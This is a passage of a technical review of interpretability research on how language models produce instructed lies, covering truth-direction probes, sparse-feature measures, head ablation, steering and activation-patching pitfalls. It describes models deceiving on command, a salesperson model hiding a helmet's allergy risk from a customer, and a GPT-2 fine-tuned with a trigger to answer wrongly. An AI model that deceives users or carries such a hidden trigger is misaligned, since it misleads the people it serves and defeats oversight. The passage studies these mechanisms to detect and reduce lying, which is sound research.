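This is enough to produce the pattern across the models, without assuming anything about whether they can deceive. A model that does not follow the instruction prepares the same answer in both runs, so its directions stay parallel whatever the reason. The instruction may have been too hard for it, or its training may have made it answer truthfully anyway. Yang acknowledges in the post that the group tried only one style of prompt and that small models might lie under another.

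A useful control would be to prompt Qwen-1.8B to swap the labels "true" and "false", with no mention of lying. If it failed at that too, its parallel directions would reflect a general difficulty with reversing an answer. Qwen-14B allows another test, because it sometimes answers truthfully when told to lie. An experimenter could compute the truth direction separately for its lies and its truthful replies under the same lying prompt. If the direction turned only in the lies, the turn would depend on the answer given rather than on a fixed ability of the model.

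The first two changes occurred in models of every size, so the small models' activity differed both with the instruction and with the truth of the statement. But they lacked the step that combines the two into a reversed answer. This combination is the exclusive or (XOR) from the earlier calculation.

The parallel directions in Qwen-1.8B may be partly due to its model family, not just its size. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compared how models process a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, with no lying involved. The two paths through the layers turned away from each other in Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and StableLM-2 1.6B, with cosines falling to between 0.62 and 0.69, but not in Qwen2 1.5B, which is almost the same size as the StableLM model. This turn is much smaller than a reversal, and its cosine is a different measure from the cosine between truth directions.

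"Universal" is too strong a word for the third stage, although the workshop paper applies it to all three. The paper also claims that the third stage predicts which models can deceive, and that claim depends on some models not completing it.

### Where interventions worked

Yang, Sun and Buzsáki also used patching to find which parts of the models cause the lies. As in Llama-2-70b, a small set of layers and attention heads was responsible, and in every model tested, these were where the truth directions turn. Steering reduced lying effectively only when applied to those layers. These results are better evidence than the geometry that the third stage matters.

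If the honest activity in a patch comes from a run on the same statement, it may carry either the honest instruction or the finished answer, the same ambiguity as with the 46 heads. Steering, which usually adds the average honest activity minus the average lying activity, can avoid this. If half the statements are true and half are false, and the model follows the instructions, then the truth of the statements and the model's answers both cancel out, leaving only the effect of the instruction. The resulting vector contains no information about whether a particular statement, such as "Tokyo is in Japan", is true. If adding it makes the model answer correctly across many statements, the model must be combining it with facts it already has.

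This argument only works if truthful answers become more common, because a lower lying score alone could mean that the model is producing more winks or favouring one word regardless of the statement.

Two effects could explain why steering would work only in the middle of the network. If researchers add the vector too early, attention heads in later layers may still bring in the lying instruction from other tokens. If they add it too late, the model may already have combined the instruction with the truth and prepared its answer.

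Jayabahu's steering results fit the idea that behaviour follows the answer signal in later layers. At layer 32 of a model instructed to deceive, adding the direction that decoded the truth best changed behaviour less than adding the one fitted only on ally trials. On rival trials where the secret bit was 1, the share of truthful replies ranged from 37% to 52% with the first direction and from 16% to 93% with the second. However, each intervention pushed every trial the same way, so it may have favoured one answer without changing how the model used the truth.

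### Perception and action

Yang's post compares a model's layers to the sensory and motor systems of a brain, with functions such as memory in between. On this view, some late layers work like a motor system, and the third stage is where the model begins the act of lying. This fits the simpler account of the reversal better than it fits the idea of inverted truth, because a model could prepare a false answer without changing how it represents what is true.

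The post also suggests that the third stage may set up a long course of action, such as a lie that continues for several sentences. This would explain behaviour like Llama-3-70b's story about the aliens and their disco records. But the measurements come from a single token before the reply begins, so they can't show what controls the sentences that follow. Llama-2-70b-chat sometimes lied and then corrected itself, so the opening doesn't commit a model to the rest of the lie. Researchers could test the idea by patching the activity at that token, writing the first word of the reply themselves, and checking whether the model still elaborates on the falsehood.

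## Truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2

Unlike the experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, the study by Long and colleagues includes a neutral prompt, which doesn't ask for lies but leaves out the words "honest", "truthful" and "correctly". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the neutral and truthful prompts produce very similar activity, while the deceptive prompt produces a large shift between layers 10 and 16. This is good evidence that the shift is not just the effect of changing some words, but much weaker evidence about where the model turns a true answer into a false one.

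### Which models obeyed

The simple statements cover city locations, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and general science. Long and colleagues also use negated versions, pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and comparisons of numbers. They include two messier sets: CounterFact, which has 31,960 factual claims, and CommonClaim, which has 4,450 sentences that GPT-3 wrote, including the false claim "Crazy ants have taken over Cape Canaveral."

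The table shows how often each model's answer matched the facts, so a perfect liar would score 0% under the deceptive prompt.

| Model | Simple, neutral | Simple, deceptive | Negated, deceptive | CommonClaim, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 10.3% | 32.4% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 60.2% | 68.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | 49.4% | 57.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 15.9% | 44.4% | 43.1% |
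| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 92.2% | 61.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 78.6% | 85.5% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0% | 59.8% | 69.1% | 55.0% |

The paper says all these models readily follow deceptive instructions, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B lied reliably, and only on simple statements. Mistral almost never lied about those. The 70-billion-parameter Llama told the truth far more often than the 8-billion one, but in Llama 2 only the largest model lied reliably, so size alone doesn't determine how reliably a model lies. Gemma-2-2B scored within 0.1 points of 50% on both CounterFact and CommonClaim. Each dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, so the model may have given the same answer nearly every time.

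Long and colleagues studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which follow instructions fairly well and already had sparse autoencoders. But Gemma still answered 44% of negated statements truthfully when told to lie. Llama scored between 52% and 54% on "or" statements under all three prompts, so it probably couldn't tell whether they were true.

The deceptive prompt combines a dishonest character with a request for an incorrect assessment, so the model could produce every false answer by following the word "incorrectly" alone. Asking an honest assistant for an incorrect assessment would separate the effects of the two instructions. This may matter because Campbell and colleagues' patch was much weaker with a prompt for "inaccurate" answers than with a prompt for lies.

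### Reading the answer at each layer

Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt at every layer to predict the answer that prompt called for, then tested the probes on topics left out of training. They used logistic regression and a method from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) that accounts for negation.

The paper reports that accuracy peaks near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. Its appendix suggests that accuracy starts to plateau near these layers rather than peak. With the second method and the truthful prompt, Llama's accuracy was 70% at layer 12, 78% at layer 14, 84% at layer 17 and still 82% at layer 32. Gemma's rose from 66% at layer 18 to 83% at layer 21 and 86% at layer 26.

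The appendix stops at layer 32 for Gemma as well, leaving out its last ten layers. This is unfortunate because something about the deceptive runs may change late in the network. Gemma's accuracy under the deceptive prompt fell from 86% at layer 28 to 75% at layer 32, while it stayed near 85% under the other two prompts.

As with any probe fitted within one condition, these probes could be reading either the truth or the coming answer.

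### Measuring the shift with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, in which most weights are zero. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one stands for a recognisable idea. The Llama dictionaries come from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) and have about 128,000 features per layer. The Gemma dictionaries come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) and have 16,384.

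For each prompt, Long and colleagues average every feature's weight over all the statements. They then compare the averages for two prompts in three ways:

- Distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of averages.
- Cosine measures whether the lists point the same way, whatever their size.
- Overlap is the number of features active under both prompts, divided by the number active under at least one. A feature counts as active if its average exceeds 0.000001.

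Suppose a dictionary had only four features, with these averages:

| Prompt | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The distance between truthful and deceptive is 5.7, the cosine is 0.36 and the overlap is one third. The distance between truthful and neutral is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.998, but the overlap is only two thirds because of one barely active feature. Overlap is therefore sensitive to very weak features. With the actual threshold, a feature would count as active even if it fired at a strength of 0.01 on just one of the 1,496 city statements.

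In Llama, all three measures comparing truthful and deceptive prompts change sharply at layers 10 to 15 for city statements and 10 to 16 for CommonClaim. Between truthful and neutral prompts, the cosine stays above 0.95 and the overlap above 0.80 throughout. In Gemma, the largest reported shift is at layer 21, though the paper's appendix describes strong shifts anywhere from layer 16 to layer 32.

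Dropping "honest", "truthful" and "correctly" from the prompt therefore changes little. But the neutral prompt adds no unusual words, so it doesn't control for how odd it is to call an assistant "dishonest" or "deceptive". A better control would describe the assistant in an equally odd way, such as bored or sarcastic, and still ask for correct answers.

Another problem is that He, Shu and colleagues trained the Llama dictionaries on the base model, before its training as a chatbot. Long and colleagues often measure activity at a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which a base model's training text would rarely contain. Anything the dictionary fails to reproduce is missing from all three measures. This mismatch affects every prompt, so it doesn't easily explain why only the deceptive one stands out, but it could change the size of the shift or the layer where it appears. Computing the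 distance and cosine on the raw activations would show whether it does.

Long and colleagues also pick out the two features at each of layers 8, 16 and 32 that differ most between truthful and deceptive prompts, and describe such features as flipping. One feature at layer 16 fires almost only under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 fires mainly under the deceptive prompt. But each layer has its own dictionary, so these are different features, and neither has flipped. Choosing the two most different features out of 128,000 also makes a large contrast very likely, and a feature that detects the word "dishonest" would show one. The team didn't switch any features off to see whether the model stopped lying.

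### Two results that miss the reversal

The probes ask whether true and false statements differ under one prompt. The sparse-feature measures ask how far the average activity moves between prompts. Neither would reveal a reversal of the truth direction. The earlier worked example, with its strengths for truth, answer and instruction, makes this clear:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
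| Strengths of truth, answer, instruction | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Accuracy of a separate probe for each prompt | 99% | 99.9% |
| Distance between the honest and lying averages | 6 | 6 |
| Cosine between the honest and lying truth directions | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The truth of the statement and the model's answer cancel out of each average, as they do in a steering vector built from balanced statements, so only the effect of the instruction remains. They cancel less completely for sparse features, since a feature might fire only for true statements under an honest prompt. Still, the measures mostly track what all the deceptive runs share, including the deceptive prompt itself.

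This also affects the interpretation of the CounterFact and CommonClaim results. Long and colleagues plotted activity for these claims along its first two principal components and found true and false statements mixed together. The sparse-feature shifts, however, looked much like those for cities, which they take as confirmation of a general reorientation between truth and lies. But a trace of the instruction would produce the same result, because the same prompt precedes every statement.

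The truth signal can be present even when the plots look mixed up. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the variation at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B lies along the truth direction. The share was 17% for simple statements about cities but only 1% for one-step sums, although a probe could still separate correct sums from incorrect ones. A plot of the two largest sources of variation can easily miss a signal that small.

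### Whether the lie arises after the peak

Long and colleagues argue that the lie must arise after the layer where the probe peaks. They say a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the required answer under all three prompts, so the model's knowledge must be intact there and later layers must change the output word. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. And if a single boundary did predict "True" for the honest run about Tokyo and Japan and "False" for the lying run, the model would already have computed the false answer by that layer. To support their argument, they would need to show that a probe trained on truthful runs still recovers the truth from deceptive runs at layer 14, and they don't report that test.

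Yang and colleagues' results for the same Llama model suggest that deceptive processing begins earlier, since the truth directions start to diverge at about layer 9 and the most influential heads are in layers 13 to 15.

They also followed individual runs through the layers, comparing honest runs, successful lies and failed lies, in which the model told the truth despite an instruction to lie. The three kinds started close together and began to separate at about layer 9. A classifier given each run's path along three directions identified its kind 90% of the time, or 77% for lying prompts not used in training, compared with 33% for guessing. The failed lies stayed close to the successful ones along the direction for the instruction, but close to the honest runs along the direction that separates success from failure. The instruction therefore affects a run even when the model doesn't follow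 it. The classifier used every layer at once, so its accuracy doesn't show at which layer the outcome becomes readable.

Failed lies also allow the test suggested earlier for Qwen-14B, which checks whether the truth direction turns only when the model actually lies. Yang and colleagues measure the turn as the largest drop in cosine from an early layer to a late one, which can be at most 2. The drop averaged 1.45 for successful lies and 1.03 for failed ones, so the turn seems to depend partly on the answer. But only six lying prompts contributed to the average for failed lies, and noise alone could produce a drop of about 1 by pulling the late cosine down to zero.

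Long and colleagues' own sparse features begin to shift at layer 10, before the probes' accuracy levels off. A weaker version of their claim is still plausible, because a model can compute its answer in the middle layers and select the word in later layers, as Llama-2-70b may do.

It is also unclear whether lying has a separate stage. Pandey reports that the heads that matter for judging facts also matter for instructed lies, although some of these heads may respond to almost any change in the prompt.

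### Statements with "not"

A direction that separates true simple statements from false ones can fail completely when the statements contain "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann first showed. To explain this, Bürger and colleagues recorded activity at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and modelled it as

activity = topic average + t·G + t·p·P

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a simple statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P points from false to true for simple statements but from true to false for negated ones. True statements therefore separate from false ones along G + P if they are simple and along G − P if they are negated. If G and P are perpendicular, with lengths g and q, the cosine between these two directions is (g² − q²)/(g² + q²). The same formula gives the cosine between the honest and lying truth directions, with the answer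 in place of P.

The true, negated statement "Paris is not in Australia" has a product t·p of −1, the same as the false statement "Paris is in Australia". P therefore tracks whether a statement would be true without the "not". A layer could compute this just from whether Paris and Australia are associated, without determining whether the whole sentence is true.

Poulis and colleagues tracked the two directions, P and G, across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple city statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they worked on both simple and negated statements. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and G about 10%. They explained equal shares at layer 12, and G explained more by layer 16. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated statements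 depends more on the model than on the type of probe, but within a single model it clearly depends on the layer too.

In Llama, the honest and lying truth directions begin to diverge before the general truth direction becomes dominant. This complicates the idea that a lying model first computes whether a statement is true and then inverts the answer. In the early layers, the honest and lying runs may share only an association between Tokyo and Japan.

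Word association can't explain the reversal, because Tokyo and Japan are associated under either instruction. But it could be mistaken for a truth signal that persists in the lying runs. The earlier proposal was to add the honest and lying truth vectors so that the answer cancels out. It should therefore use equal numbers of simple and negated statements, so that the association cancels out too.

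Long and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 21 of Gemma, under the truthful prompt, the method that allows for negation was 83% accurate, compared with 72% for ordinary logistic regression.

The layers that Poulis and colleagues found may not carry over exactly to prompts that tell the model to lie, because in their main analysis the model only read each statement. When they asked whether the statement was correct and ended the prompt with "Answer:", the truth directions for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to the original ones. The directions stayed close to the original if the prompt included the question but not "Answer:". This fits the idea that an answer signal appears once the model is about to reply. But a meaningless opening followed by "Answer:" also changed the directions, though by less.

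Probes can detect the truth of sums only at much later layers than the truth of city statements. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums still had an AUROC of only about 0.65. If a model has to solve a sum before it can lie about the result, the lie may also start at a later layer.

### How stable a truth direction is

A truth direction also depends on what the experimenter counts as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements that are neither true nor false. Some were about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They trained a probe with all these statements labelled as not true, then retrained it with some labelled as true. Across sixteen models, the statements about the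 unfamiliar, invented places moved the probe's boundary the most.

A later version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models and adds a test of behaviour. After relabelling, the probe stopped accepting a median of less than 2% of true statements about cities and less than 8% of those about word definitions. Putting 100 statements in the prompt as context had a much larger effect. When those statements were about invented places, the models stopped accepting about half of the true city statements they had accepted before, compared with a median of 27% when they were about fictional places.

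The two tests change different things, so together they don't establish that the models hold steady beliefs that their answers fail to reflect. Relabelling retrains the probe on the same activations, while the added context can change the activations. Dies and colleagues trained and tested their probes on statements without that context. To find out whether the truth direction survives the added context, they would need to run the original probe on activations recorded after the 100 statements. Similarly, a truth direction that barely moves when an experimenter changes the labels may still shift when a prompt tells the model to lie.

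## Blocking parts of the network while it composes a lie

A model that lies about the capital of Australia has to come up with a wrong city, which gives researchers more to trace than a true-or-false question, where only one lie is possible. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University switched off parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it prepared such lies, and the model often told the truth instead. The parts that mattered most were in the first half of the network, at the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer.

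This is good evidence that the model needs those parts to lie on command, but weaker evidence that they are specialised for lying, because other instructions that change the model's usual answer may depend on them too.

### Lies in the model's own words

A typical prompt asks for a one-word answer, adds "Tell a lie or deceive the user", and then asks a factual question. Some versions only ask for an incorrect answer. The honest prompts just ask the question.

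A return to the truth is more informative with free-form answers than in the true-or-false experiments, because a damaged model would hardly ever produce "Canberra" by accident.

Huan and colleagues measure lying in two ways. The first is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer under a lying prompt. The second is a "liar score" based on another model's judgement of the reply, with 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a less convincing one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. A lower liar score doesn't necessarily mean more honesty. If every reply starts as a convincing lie, the average falls from 9 to 7 whether an intervention turns a third of the replies into gibberish or makes 22% of them truthful.

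### Reading each layer as if it were the last

The logit lens takes the model's final scoring step, a rescaling followed by multiplication by a matrix U, and applies it to the vector from an earlier layer:

scores at layer l = rescale(hₗ) · U

The highest-scoring token is what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The lens needs no training, but it can miss information that an earlier layer stores in a form that only later layers turn into words.

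Llama's chat template puts five tokens between the question and the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Huan and colleagues call the first four "dummy tokens" because they are the same for every question. When the model was told to lie about Australia's capital, the lens showed:

| Token | Leading answers | Prediction at the last layer |
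|---|---|---|
| Question mark | "Canberra" | Marker that ends the user's turn |
| Marker that opens the header | "New York", "Sydney", "Perth" | "assistant" |
| Line break | "Melbourne" | "Melbourne" |

The instruction to lie comes before the question, so the model already had access to it at the question mark, but still favoured the correct city there. Wrong cities first appeared at the template tokens, where the model was also less certain, spreading its probability over several cities.

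Huan and colleagues call this rehearsal, and note that it also happens when the model is honest. On their project page, the honest run repeatedly shows "Canberra" before the answer begins, and only the change of city is specific to the lying run.

The lens doesn't show whether the model uses these early candidates. In this example the model answered "Melbourne", which wasn't among the leading candidates at the header marker. The team had to interfere with the template tokens to find out whether they contribute to the lie.

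### Blocking the template tokens

The researchers set the outputs of chosen parts to zero, or stopped one group of tokens from attending to another, and averaged the results over 200 examples. They blocked five neighbouring layers at a time in the first three tests and one in the fourth.

| What they blocked | Where it disrupted lying most |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks at the template tokens | Layers 1–15, especially around layer 2 |
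| Attention from the template tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" | Around layer 10 |
| Attention from the template tokens to words such as "lie" | Around layers 11–12 |
| All attention output at the last token | Around layer 13 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the template tokens as a scratchpad, where it collects the subject and the instruction before the last token reads the result. Blocking the route through these tokens was enough to disrupt lying, even though the last token could attend to the word "lie" directly, which supports their conclusion. The conclusion also fits the earlier patching of 46 heads in Llama 2, which had almost no effect when done at the last token alone.

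The order of the first two readings is less certain. A five-layer window centred on layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12, and one centred on layer 12 covers layers 10 to 14, so the model could read the subject and the instruction in the same layers.

The team confirmed that the model went back to giving the true answer when they blocked feed-forward layers. Blocking attention to "Australia" might instead lower the liar score because the model can't produce a convincing lie without information about the question's subject.

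Honest answers were mostly unaffected when the researchers blocked the feed-forward modules or the attention outputs at the template tokens. Around layer 2, however, blocking the feed-forward modules lowered the honest score too. The researchers attribute this to the model phrasing the truth in a way that their automatic scoring rejected. Even so, the intervention changed honest replies at the depth where it disrupted lying most. In the last-token test, the liar score was lowest at layer 0, a result the project page describes as not specific to lying. The middle-layer results are therefore better evidence of processing specific to lying than the early-layer results.

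Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern later in the network. The paper locates lying in layers 13 to 23 of 28 in one passage and layers 10 to 20 in another. In Llama, the range was layers 10 to 15 of 32.

### Twelve heads out of 1,024

Huan and colleagues then zeroed one attention head at a time. At layers 13 and 15 of Llama, only a few of the 64 heads made much difference. To find the best combination across the whole network, they used a greedy search. They found the head whose removal reduced lying most, kept it switched off, then looked for the best second head, and so on.

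The test used questions that the model almost always answered correctly when told to be honest and incorrectly when told to lie. With 12 attention heads switched off, the model gave wrong answers when told to lie about as rarely as it normally did when told to be honest. The result is based on the probability of the correct answer, so gibberish can't explain it.

In a longer reply, the unmodified model described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 attention heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon, even though it was told to make up an answer.

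Choosing 12 heads this way means comparing about 12,200 options, so some heads may have qualified by chance. Testing the chosen heads on new questions and comparing them with random sets of 12 would help check this. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses similar controls in reasoning models, with random and layer-matched heads.

### Steering and its costs

Switching heads off is all or nothing, so the team also tried steering. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt asks for a factual description of France's capital, and the other asks the model to say intentionally that the capital is Berlin. At each layer from 10 to 15, they computed the difference in activity between the prompts in each pair, then took the main direction of those differences.

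When prompts asked for lies, adding this direction at full strength towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. Steering the other way reduced it to 0%. Steering worked, but much less completely than switching off the 12 heads, although the two tests used different questions.

The researchers measured the cost on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

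| Steering | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half strength towards lying | 57.1% |
| None | 61.3% |
| Half strength towards honesty | 59.4% |
| Full strength towards honesty | 59.7% |

Steering in either direction lowered accuracy, so some of the loss may come simply from disturbing the network. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may share neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking, but MMLU doesn't test that.

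They also built a direction that separates lies of commission, which state something false, from lies of omission, which leave something out. When prompts called for lies of commission, steering away from such lies reduced their frequency from 75% to 6%. But the direction runs from one kind of lie to the other, so the steering could have replaced lies of commission with lies of omission.

In a third test, the model played a salesperson who knew a product's faults. Steering towards honesty usually reduced sales, but at the same level of honesty, steered salespeople sold more than unsteered ones, whose honesty depended only on which of 20 personalities the prompt assigned. In one case, the product was a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users. Without steering, the model told a customer with sensitive skin that only a "tiny fraction" of buyers had experienced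 problems. With steering, it disclosed the risk in its first reply.

### Three claims about a part

Researchers often say they have found the part of a network responsible for lying. The claim can mean at least three things, and each requires a different test.

| Claim | Test | Evidence from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The part carries the lie | Copying its activity from a lying run into an honest run makes the model lie | The team didn't copy activity between runs |
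| The lie needs the part | Removing it from a lying run makes the model tell the truth | Good for the early feed-forward blocks at the template tokens and for the 12 heads together |
| The part serves lying in particular | Removing it leaves other tasks intact, including those that also change the usual answer | Plain honest answers mostly survive blocking at the template tokens |

The study mainly supports the second claim. Huan and colleagues go further and conclude that the template tokens are "specifically used for lying". However, their honest prompts only ask for the usual answer. The lens already shows "Canberra" at the question mark, so the model may be able to retrieve it from there at the last token without using the template tokens. Any instruction to give a different answer might require extra processing at the template tokens, whether or not the answer is a lie.

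A better control would be to ask for a large Australian city other than the capital, so that "Sydney" would be a true answer. If blocking the template tokens changed the answer to "Canberra", the model would be using those tokens to depart from its usual answer. If blocking them changed "Sydney" only under the lying prompt, the case for a mechanism specific to lying would be much stronger.

The model also answers truthfully by default. Damaging any part that receives, stores or applies the instruction to lie could therefore make it tell the truth, just as damaging the parts that process a translation instruction could make a model reply in English.

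### Zero is a signal too

Setting a head's output to zero does more than remove its information, because later layers still process the zero as a value. Suppose a head outputs 9 in honest runs and 11 in lying runs, and later layers produce a lie if the value is above 10. Setting the output to zero makes the model tell the truth. In a second network, the head outputs 11 in honest runs and 9 in lying runs, and later layers produce a lie if the value is below 10. Setting that head to zero leaves the lie in place, so zeroing identifies only the first head even though both carry the same information.

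Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", or inserting misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they replace a part's output with the constant that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it should complete with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the output with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with the part's average output. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical part therefore came from using zero as the replacement.

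This makes the sizes of the effects in Llama hard to interpret. The location of the important heads is better supported, because the heads that Yang and colleagues found by patching in average activity are at about the same depth in this model.

The choice of replacement can also affect where an effect appears. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. They disrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's name or swapping in another landmark, then restored the original activity in some layers. With noise, the effect of restoring the feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. With a swapped landmark, the peak was two to five times smaller and barely stood out. They recommend swaps because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

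The equivalent for lying would be to replace a head's activity with activity from an honest run that gives a different answer, as in the mismatched-donor test for Llama 2.

Zhang and Nanda also found that patching several layers together exaggerates a peak. With five-layer windows, the size Huan and colleagues used, the peak was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching those layers individually. Layers may have an effect together that none has alone, so a dip at layer 10 reflects the whole window from layer 8 to layer 12.

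The choice of metric also affects which heads a search finds. In GPT-2 small, two heads lower the correct name's score, but Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured the name's probability. Disrupting the prompt had already left that probability at about 0.03, so no head could lower it much further. They found both heads when they measured the difference between the scores for the right and wrong names, before the model converts those scores into probabilities. In the search for 12 heads in Llama, the correct answer had a probability below 0.1 when the model lied, so the search could find heads that support lying but would barely detect heads that counteract it.

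### When later layers compensate

Removing part of a network can also make that part look less important than it is, because other parts may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer changed. In one example, after they replaced layer 18's output, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than usual. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

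In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that normally adds 10 points to an answer's score might therefore lower the score by only 3. A researcher who measured only the final answer would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution.

The greedy search in Llama partly allows for this. Once the search turns off the first head, a head that compensates for it becomes more important, so the search can find that head next. But if two heads can fully replace each other, removing either one alone has no effect, and the search may miss both.

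Compensation also weakens the comparison with honest answers. The model still answers "Canberra" when a researcher blocks the template tokens, so it can answer honestly without them. But it might normally use those tokens and switch to another route only when they are blocked.

McGrath and colleagues' results are also a reason to be careful with the logit lens, which measures what a layer contributes directly to the output. Later blocks may cancel part of that contribution, so a city that ranks first halfway through the network may have little influence on the final answer.

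### The right answer by an unusual route

An intervention can even produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 2, so h = (2, 0, 2), and the donor's input is 6, so its activity is (6, 0, 6). A researcher patches only the direction that combines the first two units equally. This changes their sum from 2 to the donor's 6 and leaves their difference at 2, which gives h = (4, 2, 2). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, or 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as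 if the researcher had patched the third unit.

In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found one direction in a feed-forward block that seemed to carry the order of two names in a sentence. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, patching the rest removed only 13.5% of the preference.

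Huan and colleagues removed whole blocks and heads, so this illusion doesn't apply to their experiments. Steering uses single directions, but it adds them to the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. A broader form of the problem still applies. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often create activity unlike anything in the model's normal runs. They add that this can be harmless, depending on the claim. Such activity is acceptable if the claim is only that an intervention makes a model more honest, but not if it is about how the model normally lies.

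Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They gave four language models hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then ran 1.4 million interventions and checked which successful ones stopped working when they switched the pathways off.

Measuring how unusual the altered activity looked was a poor way to detect successes through a hidden pathway. On a task with gendered pronouns, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so these successes tended to look more normal than the others. Liu and Chen's own test restricts each neuron in the layers after the intervention to the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons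 outside their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

They found little sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on one grammar task, but only when they trained a direction to change the answer and excluded the parts of the activity most likely to carry the real signal. A search over whole attention heads has far fewer options and less chance of succeeding through an unusual route.

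The same test would be easy to apply to Llama's 12 heads. A researcher would switch them off under the lying prompt and keep every later neuron within the range it shows when the model answers "Canberra" honestly. If the model still answered "Canberra", it would probably be producing the true answer the way it usually does. If the answer changed, switching off the heads without that limit would still make the model honest, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model normally lies.

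## Lies compared with mistakes

A lie is usually also a wrong answer. If a model's activity differs between naming Canberra and naming Sydney as Australia's capital, the error alone may explain the difference. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a third run in which the model gives a wrong answer by mistake.

Two 2026 studies are relevant to whether lies and mistakes differ inside a language model. One includes a model trained only on wrong answers, and the other compares models trained on right answers with models trained on wrong ones. Both report nearly perfect separation, but the first result could come from extra words in the prompt, and the second from traces of the training.

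### A trigger, a lie and a mistake

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) to answer questions wrongly if they contained a trigger and correctly otherwise. A second copy learned only wrong answers, with no trigger. Nyoma calls this copy a "naive liar" because its training gave it no true answer to contradict.

Nyoma compares the runs by their residual rank. At each layer, the activations of all the tokens form a matrix H with one row per token. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how much activity lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, largest first. Residual rank is the share left over after the first eight:

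RR(H) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

It is 0 if eight directions capture everything, and it rises as the activity spreads over more of them. Nyoma takes a high value as a sign of competing structure, such as a known truth alongside a false answer. The table gives averages over all layers:

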